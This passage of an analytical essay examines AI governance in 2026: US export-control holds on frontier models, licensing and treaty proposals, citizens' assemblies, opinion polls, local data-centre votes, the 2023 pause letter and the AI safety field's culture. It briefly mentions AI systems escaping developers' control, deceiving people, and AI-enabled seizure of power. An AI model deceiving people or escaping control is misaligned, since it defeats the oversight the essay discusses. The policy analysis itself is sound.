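Even a power that only lets its holder block things can be arbitrary. In June and July 2026 the US government held back several frontier models. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar abilities, and OpenAI had to delay the full release and divide the model into restricted tiers.

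According to Nolan, the administration did this "with few rules or transparency". Export controls are law, but Congress designed them to keep sensitive goods and technology away from foreign buyers, and they did not provide a published standard for deciding when an AI model is too dangerous to sell. The main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, also exempts officials from most of the usual duties to invite public comment on new rules and leaves companies little room to challenge decisions in court.

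These restrictions are evidence that governments can interrupt the race. A few officials took two leading models off the market for weeks, without a treaty or a new act of Congress. But the officials also did much of what critics of central control fear. When officials decide case by case and don't publish their reasons, competitors can't tell how to get their own models approved, and the public can't tell whether companies are being treated equally. Officials could favour a friendly company without anyone being able to prove it.

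A licensing law could give officials less discretion than they had in mid-2026. Anthropic's framework lists the failures that would allow an agency to act, and suggests that the agency might have to go to court for each remedy. In his post on X, Amodei praises "the decentralizing power of objective and fair institutional processes" and compares them to courts, which can be stuffy but protect vulnerable people better than a mob does. By that standard, the mid-2026 restrictions were poor regulation, even if the models were dangerous. In the same post, though, he welcomes the administration's reported plans for testing models before release, while reserving judgement on the details.

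### Who could change the decisions

Democracies give unelected experts a great deal of power. Central bankers set interest rates and drug regulators decide which medicines people can buy. Most people don't consider this undemocratic, because elected legislators wrote the experts' instructions and can rewrite them. By the same reasoning, an AI licensing agency created by Congress would be no less democratic than a drug regulator, because voters who disliked the results could elect people who would change its powers or abolish it.

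An international cap would be harder for voters to change. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the council needs unanimity to make new policy, so if Americans elected a government that wanted a higher limit, China could block it. The US could then raise its limit only by leaving the agreement, which might restart the race. People in countries outside the council would be affected by its decisions but have no vote on them. This is a real loss of democratic control, although those people also have no vote on what OpenAI or Anthropic does now.

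The agreements with evaluators are further from democratic control than either of these. OpenAI and Anthropic set the terms, and disputes at OpenAI go to its executives and a committee of its foundation's board. Elected officials can widen the evaluators' access only through legislation.

The power to revise a decision is also of little use to people who can't judge the decision. If a company removes most of the evidence from a safety report, legislators have to take the evaluators' conclusions on trust. One remedy is to let a few elected representatives read the full report in secret, as members of intelligence committees read classified material, though the public would still have to trust that small group.

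Central control becomes undemocratic when elected representatives can't revise it. Even when they can, elections alone don't keep it from being arbitrary. The administration that restricted models in mid-2026 answered to an elected president, and voters could choose a different president in 2028. Until then, a company or citizen who thought a decision was unfair needed published rules to point to and a court that could enforce them.

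A single AGI project could also make its leaders too powerful for anyone to overrule. A legislature can repeal a bad licensing law, but it might not be able to take power back from a small group that had used AI to gain control of the army, the economy and the flow of information. The case for keeping decisions revisable is therefore strongest against the plans that would create the most powerful institutions. It also applies to a private company that wins the race to AGI under today's rules.

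## Democratic alternatives and how the proposals compare

Voters could control an AI licensing agency through their representatives and still never get a say in whether anyone should build AGI. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that he constantly stresses in his essays the need for "legitimate democratic processes" to govern AI. Lovely (2026) replied in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that a democratic approach is incompatible with trying to replace people with machines, because "no one voted for this".

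Critics like Lovely want the public to choose what AI is for and who gains from it, as well as how fast it arrives. The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier give an example in *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026). An AI assistant could give a doctor more time with each patient, or the managers of the practice could use it to give that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors. A rule that delayed the assistant by a year would only postpone that choice.

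### Acemoglu and Johnson on steering technology

The best-known argument that societies can make such choices is in *Power and Progress* (2023), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. They reject the common belief that better technology sooner or later makes everyone richer. Employers compete for workers, and so raise wages, when one more worker would add a lot to output. A machine can raise average output per worker without raising the amount that one more worker would add. For example, an automated factory with one watchman produces a huge amount per worker, but its owner has no use for a second watchman.

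Acemoglu and Johnson argue that early British textile factories made a few people rich but hardly raised workers' incomes for almost a century. Wages rose later, partly because railways and newer industries created new kinds of jobs, and partly because workers formed unions and won the vote. In their account, workers benefited from the machines only after they gained some power over how employers used them.

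Tax law can also steer technology. The two economists complain that the United States taxes employment more heavily than equipment and software. If taxes add 25 percent to the cost of a worker and 5 percent to the cost of a machine, a worker who costs $100,000 before tax ends up costing $125,000, and a $115,000 machine ends up costing $120,750. The company would buy the machine, even though the worker costs less before tax. Equal tax rates would reverse that decision without forbidding anything.

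Acemoglu and Johnson would even out these taxes, break up the largest technology companies and subsidise technology that makes workers more useful. Their main evidence that technology can be steered this way is renewable energy, where campaigners changed public opinion, governments subsidised wind and solar power, and prices fell steeply.

But cheap solar power didn't get rid of coal. The world burned more coal in 2024 than in 2010. Subsidies for useful AI tools might likewise produce better tools while companies kept building AGI. Energy was also an easier case because no government feared that a rival with more solar panels would dominate the world.

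### Taxes, antitrust and a public model

Nathan Sanders and Schneier apply similar reasoning to AI companies. They quote Chiang's 2021 remark that "most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism". A model mixing up facts is a technical problem, but who pays for its electricity and who keeps the profits depend on incentives. Sanders and Schneier point out that the technology doesn't force companies to keep retraining models at the largest possible scale or to run them on every web search.

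They want companies to pay the energy and environmental costs of AI, and governments to tax the profits, redistribute them and enforce antitrust law strictly. Corporations would also owe legal duties to people other than their majority shareholders. As an example of AI built for the public, they praise Apertus, a model that Swiss universities, research funders and supercomputing centres made together. Its developers used public computers, hydropower and data licensed for AI, and had no need to make a profit.

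The two reject pauses in AI research, moratoria on data centres and federal screening of frontier models. They object first that these measures treat AI's development as a technical problem and ignore the social problems behind it. This objection has some merit, since a pause alone would leave the same owners with the same incentives. They also think the success of Chinese developers, who give away efficient models that can run on modest hardware, shows that keeping AI secret or pledging to scale back its deployment is futile.

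The argument about China is in tension with the rest of their essay. They treat American companies' behaviour as a product of rules that people can change, but treat China's behaviour as a reason not to attempt restraint. China's success is good evidence against an American pause that China doesn't join, but much weaker evidence against a treaty that China signs, such as the one Scher and colleagues drafted.

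Strong antitrust enforcement could also make the race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more rivals usually means less safety, and antitrust law already makes it risky for companies to agree on a pause. Nathan Sanders and Schneier may not mind, because they want to steer AI without slowing it. Their reforms would greatly affect who profits from AI but would do very little about a system that escapes its developers' control.

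Apertus also shows how the proposals can conflict. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. At the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 6 × 10^24 operations. That is below Aguirre's proposed threshold for reporting a training run, but six times the limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty. The treaty would let people keep using Apertus, but it would forbid Switzerland, if it joined, to train a successor of the same size, so a plan to stop the race would also block one of the critics' favourite alternatives to it.

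### An assembly as a witness

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, propose that ordinary people set the pace through a global citizens' assembly. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Organisers of such assemblies usually choose members by lot, so that they resemble the wider population, and then give them evidence and time to discuss it. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) had already argued for random selection.

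Landemore and Tang describe a race between American companies inside a race between the United States and China. "If we slow down, China wins" is the companies' main argument against binding rules, and ending the race between countries would remove this excuse. Landemore and Tang think both races are stag hunts, in which each side would hold back if it were confident that the others would too. The players therefore need reliable evidence about each other more than they need a world government to force them to hold back.

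That evidence would come from inspection. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to admit outside evaluators, but the companies engage the evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves, so a Chinese official has little reason to rely on these evaluators' reports. Landemore and Tang therefore want to combine verification with a witness that every side finds credible, and they give the assembly that role.

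Whether a company paces could depend on whether it can believe that its rival will too. Suppose a company does better by pacing only if its rival is more than 50 percent likely to pace, and it puts that chance at 40 percent. Inspectors clear every rival that paces, but also half of those that cheat. In 100 such cases, they would clear all 40 honest rivals and 30 of the 60 cheats. After a clean report, the company should put the chance that its rival is honest at 40 in 70, or 57 percent, so pacing is now the better choice.

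If inspectors missed 80 percent of cheats, they would clear 48 of them, and the chance would rise only to 45 percent, so the company would race. An assembly couldn't make inspectors better at finding hidden chips, but it could reduce the suspicion that somebody had paid or pressured them to look away. Neither better detection nor less suspicion helps with a government that would race even if it knew its rival had stopped. Trump's view that whoever wins AI "wins" suggests he may see the contest that way.

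An assembly would also need a suitable job. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, advises against asking citizens to diagnose technical failures, because they usually lack the specialised knowledge and giving them the details could be dangerous. Emergencies may also require a faster response than an assembly can give. However, an assembly could set norms about safety and responsibility, such as how much risk a company may impose on everybody else, and leave evaluators to judge whether a model stays within the limit. That would take an important decision away from the companies. But nobody can yet measure the chance of a catastrophe well, so much would still depend on the evaluators' own judgement.

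Citizens' assemblies have a mixed record of influencing governments. Ireland held a referendum on abortion in 2018 after its assembly recommended changing the constitution, and voters approved the change. In France, 150 citizens drew up 149 proposals on climate policy. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on unfiltered, but he dropped or weakened many. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* makes a related objection to the scholarly focus on random selection and deliberation, and recommends studying "enduring democratic publics" instead. Unlike an assembly, which disbands when it finishes, a union or a political party is still there at the next election to punish a politician who ignored it.

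### Asking a billion people what AI is for

An assembly that controlled only the pace of development would leave companies to decide what to build. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, written a month before her essay with Tang, proposed a way to ask the public what they should build. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 17 Nobel laureates, had just called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI for the benefit of society, but Landemore noted that their call gave the public no role in steering it.

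Under her plan, ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI would ask their users what they want AI to do for them, "if anything", what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models would turn the answers into a draft constitution for AI within months, which people would then debate online. Local and national assemblies would follow, with referendums where possible, and then a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the draft. If AI advanced too fast for the later stages, the world would at least have the first draft.

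Companies have tried smaller versions. In 2023 Anthropic and a partner organisation asked about 1,000 Americans for principles and trained a model on them, which made its answers less biased in some areas. Meta had nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries deliberate online about harassment in virtual reality. These trials are good evidence that large consultations are practical, but no evidence that a company would follow the results. Anthropic went back to a small internal team, with some outside advice, to write its 2026 constitution for Claude.

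Landemore accepts that chatbot users may not represent humanity and that models would distort what they said. She cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found that some models were more secular or individualist than any of the societies surveyed. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026), an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, gives a reason to keep the companies out altogether: "only an independent founder can write rules that bind the powerful". It proposes that civil society build the alternative. Landemore turns to the companies because no government can reach so many people so quickly, but the companies would then be running a consultation on whether they should be restrained.

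### What Americans have told pollsters

Opinion polls are faster and do not involve the companies. In September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults online and by telephone. According to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 percent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8 percent too slowly, and about a quarter at about the right pace. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, but 54 percent of Republicans chose "too fast".

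Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about 8 in 10 adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half gave the same importance to competing with China. People rated each aim separately, so they didn't have to choose between them. Even so, competition with China, the reason officials most often give for hurrying, matters less to the public than human control, which is one of the main reasons for slowing down.

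Other polls have found similar results. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55 and 77 percent of respondents said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The pollsters all worded their questions differently, which probably accounts for some of the spread.

Lovely may be right that the public would vote against AGI if it got the chance, but these poll answers don't prove it. Someone who fears for their job, someone who fears extinction and someone who would like AGI in 2040 could all answer "too fast". The question about speed also didn't cover what people would give up for a slower pace, such as earlier medical treatments or a lead over China. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, writes that polls only broadly indicate how people would judge particular proposals.

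The same survey poses a problem for the view that oversight by elected politicians is democratic enough. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 39 percent of adults trusted neither to do a good job, a larger share than chose either party.

### What they voted for

The votes Americans cast on November 3, 2026 had real consequences, but they were about data centres. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (Bonatesta, 2026) counts 27 measures that passed and limited or opposed data centres, and 13 pro-development measures that failed. The only exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments.

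The measures that passed included five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Others set zoning rules or required financial guarantees from developers. In Grove City, Ohio, voters gave themselves the right to approve or refuse any development that covers more than 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts of electricity or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. Nine of the 40 results were only advisory.

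People gave local reasons for these votes. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, listed energy bills, land use and local control among their concerns, and Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, found anger over utility costs and pollution. Someone could oppose a nearby data center for these reasons and still welcome AGI.

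The bans also leave companies able to train large AI models. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, names four Ohio towns that banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts. With cooling and other equipment, one of Nvidia's H100 chips needs about 1.4 kilowatts, so a 25-megawatt site could run nearly 18,000 of them, which is within the range Barnett gives for training a frontier model. A company that wanted a larger site could build it in another town.

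Still, these voters stopped particular projects, which no poll or consultation has done. If enough towns followed them, computing power would become scarcer and more expensive, and the race might slow down even though no one had voted on whether to slow it. The results also show that a public with real power may not use it as reformers hope. Nathan Sanders and Schneier reject moratoria on data centres, but voters in Maine chose three.

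### Public consent in the safety field's own plans

Parts of the AI safety field also want public consent, which the Statement on Superintelligence makes a condition for lifting its proposed ban. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and the campaign group PauseAI joined unions and religious organisations in endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. Other backers ranged from the Progressive Democrats of America to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group.

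Unions are lasting organisations that can keep up pressure on politicians, but an endorsement from a union's leaders is not a vote by its members. The institute's 2026 Pro-Human Assembly raises a similar issue, because whom an assembly can represent depends on how organisers choose its participants. If they invite allies, the assembly is a coalition that can campaign for public consent but can't consent on the public's behalf.

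Safety campaigners and advocates of democratic control are less divided than the dispute makes them sound. Tang (2026), in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, describes signing the 2023 statement calling the prevention of extinction from AI a global priority, and counts a safety researcher at Anthropic as a friend. Tang also contributed to a series the AI Now Institute helped produce (Tang, 2026, *Democratization*). In an interview published as SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang said that safe and useful AI, such as translation, should keep accelerating, and that computing power should go to safe uses instead of systems nobody understands. Aguirre wants something similar for his controllable tools.

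The table compares the safety field's main plans by what each would settle and what part the public would play.

| Plan | What AI is for | Who gains | How fast | The public's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testing framework | Companies decide | Left to the market | No general limit | Elects legislators |
| Amodei's pacing law | Companies decide | Left to the market | Waiting periods | Elects legislators |
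| Aguirre's compute cap | Favours tools over AGI | Developers pay for some harms | Ceiling on training and use | Elects governments that make the rules |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Existing and specialised AI | Left to the market | Halts most general progress | Elects some of the governments |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Anything short of superintelligence | Not addressed | Limits only superintelligence | Must support lifting the ban |
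| Consortium proposed in 2023 | Member governments decide | Member countries share the benefits | Consortium decides | Elects some of the governments |

Most of these plans address the pace of AI development much more than who benefits from it. Only the consortium would deliberately divide the benefits, and it would also concentrate the most power. Aguirre goes furthest in describing what AI should be for, but he chose the tools himself. A government that adopted his plan could ask voters whether they agreed with his choice.

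The Statement on Superintelligence comes closest to giving the public a veto. An assembly followed by referendums could measure public support, but someone would still have to decide whose support counts. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people. If most Americans approved of superintelligence and most people elsewhere objected, a US referendum would lift the ban even though a global one would keep it.

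### Restraint across borders

Taxes, antitrust law and local votes can change how companies behave in one country, but they can't make another country slow down. A government that taxed its AI companies heavily might even worry more about falling behind. Landemore's global constitution would extend beyond one country, although no court could enforce it. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which she admits many signatories violate daily.

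Under Landemore's plan, countries and companies that refused to join or broke the rules would lose diplomatic credibility, access to joint safety research and a place in arrangements for supplying chips. Losing chips would hurt, but somebody would have to judge who had broken the rules, stop the shipments and catch smugglers, and only a few countries make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Her plan would let far more people write the rules than a compute cap would, but it would depend on much the same governments to enforce them.

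Countries have made such penalties work without a central police force. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and restricted trade in them with countries that stayed outside. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. But chemical companies could sell substitutes, and a country that cheated gained little. A government that expects lasting dominance from building the first superintelligence might accept years of trade penalties to do so.

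The United States would be hard to replace in any such arrangement, since it controls many of the chips and hosts the leading companies. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, reports that Trump said in China that his country opposes "anything to control" the technology. A citizens' assembly might cause American politicians who take that position to lose more votes. It wouldn't put similar electoral pressure on the Chinese government, which doesn't face competitive national elections.

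The Chinese and US governments would also have to accept the assembly as impartial. If seats were allocated by population, an assembly of 1,000 would have about 170 members from China and 40 from the United States. Americans might doubt that the Chinese members could speak freely, and China might suspect the organisers of sharing Western assumptions. Giving every country the same number of seats would leave the average Chinese citizen with much less representation than the average American.

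## Whether the proposals speak for the field

The six plans in the table came from only a few organisations and writers. The field has about 1,100 people, so those few could all want to change the race while most of their colleagues take it for granted.

### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was an early test of wider opinion, published about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be verifiable by outsiders and to include "all key actors", and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't act quickly. During the pause, companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit.

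The signatories wrote that companies were "locked in an out-of-control race", which sounds like Tegmark's Moloch. But they also noted that societies had held back from human cloning, and insisted that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". They asked for new regulators, tracking of large concentrations of computing power, and liability for harm. The proposed pause was narrow. Companies could have continued other research and kept existing products on the market, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

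More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when Fortune (2023) reported on it in late March, and 27,565 had signed by May 5. Most of them can't have worked in AI safety, because the field was far smaller than that. But the institute's list of prominent signatories includes several people who did, such as Häggström and Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Ó hÉigeartaigh signed too, although he had warned five years earlier against describing AI development as a race. Three people on the list were researchers at DeepMind, which would have had to stop training, but nobody on it worked at OpenAI or Anthropic.

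No company paused. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, though he added that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. Musk, who had signed the letter, launched an AI company that July.

Governments did more, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) lists some of their responses to growing concern about AI. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the federal government. The next month 28 countries meeting at Bletchley Park in England signed a declaration on catastrophic risks, and Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes. These steps gave officials more information about AI but didn't slow developers down.

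### Objections from inside the field

Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little, because he wanted an indefinite halt. Others in the field thought a pause would do harm. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Three of them opposed campaigning for a pause and one supported it.

One of the opponents, Nora Belrose, argued that a pause would make safety research worse, because researchers would have to test their ideas on weak models. She also expected a pause to drive development underground, where rules are looser, and to make a sudden jump in AI capabilities more likely once the pause ended.

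The danger of a jump depends on how long the pause lasts. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that computing power for frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. If companies kept buying chips at that rate during a six-month pause, they could train with roughly twice as much computing power when it ended. After a five-year pause they would have at least a thousand times as much, although few investors would keep paying for chips that nobody could use for training. So this objection is fairly weak against the pause the letter proposed and more serious against a long one.

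People could oppose the pause without thinking of competition as natural. Of Belrose's objections, only her worry about underground research assumes that somebody would carry on regardless, and the rest would apply even if every developer obeyed.

The interviews can't show how common her view was. Many of the 17 interviewees never mentioned a pause, and the interviewer warns readers not to count silence as disagreement. The interviewer also approached some staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers later drafted the treaty to stop the race, but nobody from the institute took part.

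### Using competition to spread safety

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that the pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense back then". He argued that the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks extra time is worth having now because researchers can learn a great deal from today's models.

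This is a good reply to anyone who wanted the six months mainly for laboratory research. But the signatories also wanted regulators, auditors and liability rules, and legislators can work on those before dangerous models exist. Anthropic admitted its first embedded evaluators in October 2026, three and a half years after the letter. Starting outside inspection earlier might have been useful even if researchers had little to learn from the models of 2023.

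Anthropic pursued what Amodei calls a "race to the top" instead of a pause. He describes the aim as making safety "something on which AI companies compete". Under this approach, a company builds models good enough to win customers and adopts safety practices that others can see. If customers, employees or officials then prefer the safer company, its rivals have a reason to copy those practices.

Companies have copied one another in this way. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic's policy may not have prompted the others, since governments were asking for such policies at the time.

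The race to the top works best for practices that are easy to see and take little time or money. OpenAI followed Anthropic in admitting outside evaluators, for example, but gave them much less access. A rival also has little commercial reason to copy a precaution that delays it by months, unless customers care a great deal about it.

The strategy also puts another company in the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams don't know anyone's ability and are as hostile as possible, a fifth team raises the risk of disaster from 75 to 80 percent. The newcomer could offset that increase by making all the teams 20 percent less hostile. But the model assumes that every team settles on the same level of safety, so it leaves out the example that an unusually careful company might set.

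Five of the 17 experts thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad. Concern about safety played some part in founding all three. Daniel Filan, one of the five, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". Another expert, Jamie Bernardi, thought OpenAI might have done more good than harm, because ChatGPT made the public and politicians pay attention to AI.

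The race to the top fits the critics' description better than any structural proposal does. Its supporters think people can change what companies compete on, but they rely on the competition continuing. Amodei also defends building AI partly by arguing that holding back could leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", which assumes that somebody will build it. A person can support both the race to the top and binding rules, as Amodei now does.

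### How ideas spread through the field

If many people in AI safety do take the race for granted, they may have picked up the assumption from one another. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined the field's web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions to study how it forms and passes on its ideas.

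They concluded that several overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, the far future and extinction risk had merged into one "epistemic community", meaning people who share both values and ways of producing knowledge. Members have moved into technology companies, universities and policy organisations, taking the community's ideas with them. Donors including the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried helped it grow. His foundation paid for many of its projects in 2022, before his company went bankrupt.

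Ahmed and colleagues describe an imaginary but typical student who joins a university club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows debates on the forums, and decides to work on AI risks. The student then takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers from the same forums after work. Someone on this path might hear many arguments about how to make AGI safe and few about whether to build it.

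People in the field have made similar complaints. Eight of the 17 experts thought AI safety was too insular, and four thought its members didn't think enough for themselves. One of them, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that lots of people were deferring to others "when they don't even realize they're deferring". Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers may have lost some of the strengths of academia by building an intellectual world of their own.

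This evidence explains how an assumption could spread without much challenge, but it doesn't show which assumptions did. Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe a culture, not to count how many of its members think the race is unstoppable. The same channels can spread the opposite view. Support for slowing AI grew in this community after Grace argued for it in 2022, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has been part of the community from the start.

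### Surveys, money and staff

Some of the experts described a habit close to the one the critics complain of. Three of the 17 said the field had underestimated what it could achieve through public opinion and policy. For a long time, most people in AI safety considered governance a dead end and hoped to solve the technical problem themselves. Bernardi blamed a mistrust of governments and too little faith that people could solve coordination problems. Holly Elmore, a campaigner for a pause, suspected that researchers wanted the solution to be technical because they enjoyed technical work.

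By 2026 the priorities of at least some leaders looked different. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports answers that 59 attendees of a private summit submitted in February of that year. Respondents could choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy, campaigns aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15 percent of the 58 people who answered the question chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of fourteen.

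This is evidence that these leaders think institutions can change, but not that the field works mainly on institutions. People asked where extra money should go tend to name whatever they think is neglected, so the answers could mean that the field still spent too little on policy and advocacy.

The organisers didn't list pausing AI as a topic. One respondent wanted to add it and give it "much more", arguing that the difficulty of a pause was "offset by how fragile all the full-speed-ahead alternatives look". Another wrote that "competition between companies and countries means we build superintelligence", which very clearly states the assumption critics object to, though each comment shows only one person's view.

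The organisers didn't pick respondents at random, and even a random sample of that size would give the 15 percent figure a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. One commenter guessed that the people invited represented about 30 percent of the thinking on AI safety and extinction risk. Another named groups with different outlooks, including the campaigners for a pause and a group around Anthropic that was "more positive on racing". An attendee thought about half of these groups were decently represented.

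The funding figures are worse. Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety research focused on alignment. The total comes from a 2023 tally, so it misses more than three years of grants, and they give no matching figure for governance. It shows that a major funder valued technical research, but not what share of the field's money went to that research.

The staff count is more useful, since it puts around 500 people in policy and advocacy. A field with that many people working on policy doesn't ignore institutions. But the count includes both people who help write voluntary testing standards and people who campaign for a treaty, and only the campaigners are trying to restructure the industry.

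These data are too limited to show which views are typical. The interviewer and the summit's organisers didn't ask everyone the most relevant questions, such as whether they would support licensing or thought people could stop the race. A survey that asked them would need a random sample from companies, universities and nonprofits. Because the field is so small, a sample of 400 would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

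### What changed in 2026

The largest show of support for restraint was the statement that company employees signed in July 2026, but it is a poor measure of opinion in the AI safety field. It drew more signatures than the field had full-time workers a year earlier, and many of those workers weren't at frontier companies. So a good share of the signatories probably work on making AI more capable.

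That makes the statement better evidence about the companies. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute could not list any prominent supporters from OpenAI or Anthropic. In 2026 the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* included OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and several of Anthropic's founders.

Some of them seem to have changed their minds about the danger. Both of Amodei's reasons for pacing were about the danger from AI, not about what his rivals were willing to do. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google who had spent three years evaluating what AI can do, wrote that the recent pace of progress had "been a shock".

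A more sceptical explanation is that company staff accept restraint only when their rivals do too, which was Anthropic's condition in June. On this view, people at the companies had long been willing to slow down together, and in 2026 they gained reason to think others would join them.

But the 2023 letter also called for all the companies to stop together, in a way that outsiders could verify. Signing it wouldn't have obliged anyone to stop alone, so company leaders who objected only to that could have supported it. That objection therefore can't fully explain why they waited until 2026.

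They also signed a much milder text in 2026, which didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Some of the executives might have signed an equally mild request in 2023.

The evidence best fits a real change of mind about the danger, at least for Amodei, combined with the old condition that rivals must slow down too. That condition doesn't amount to treating competition as natural, but it lets each company wait for another to make the first sacrifice. Anthropic has accepted only short delays on its own.

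*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a scheme that could show how much researchers' support for restraint depends on what rivals do. Researchers at leading companies, possibly including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, would pledge to walk out, but only if enough others made the same pledge. The project would also survey researchers. Suppose 5 percent said they would walk out whatever their colleagues did, and 40 percent said they would if half of the researchers at every company did. Most of the support for restraint would then be conditional, and a credible agreement could lead those researchers to act on it.
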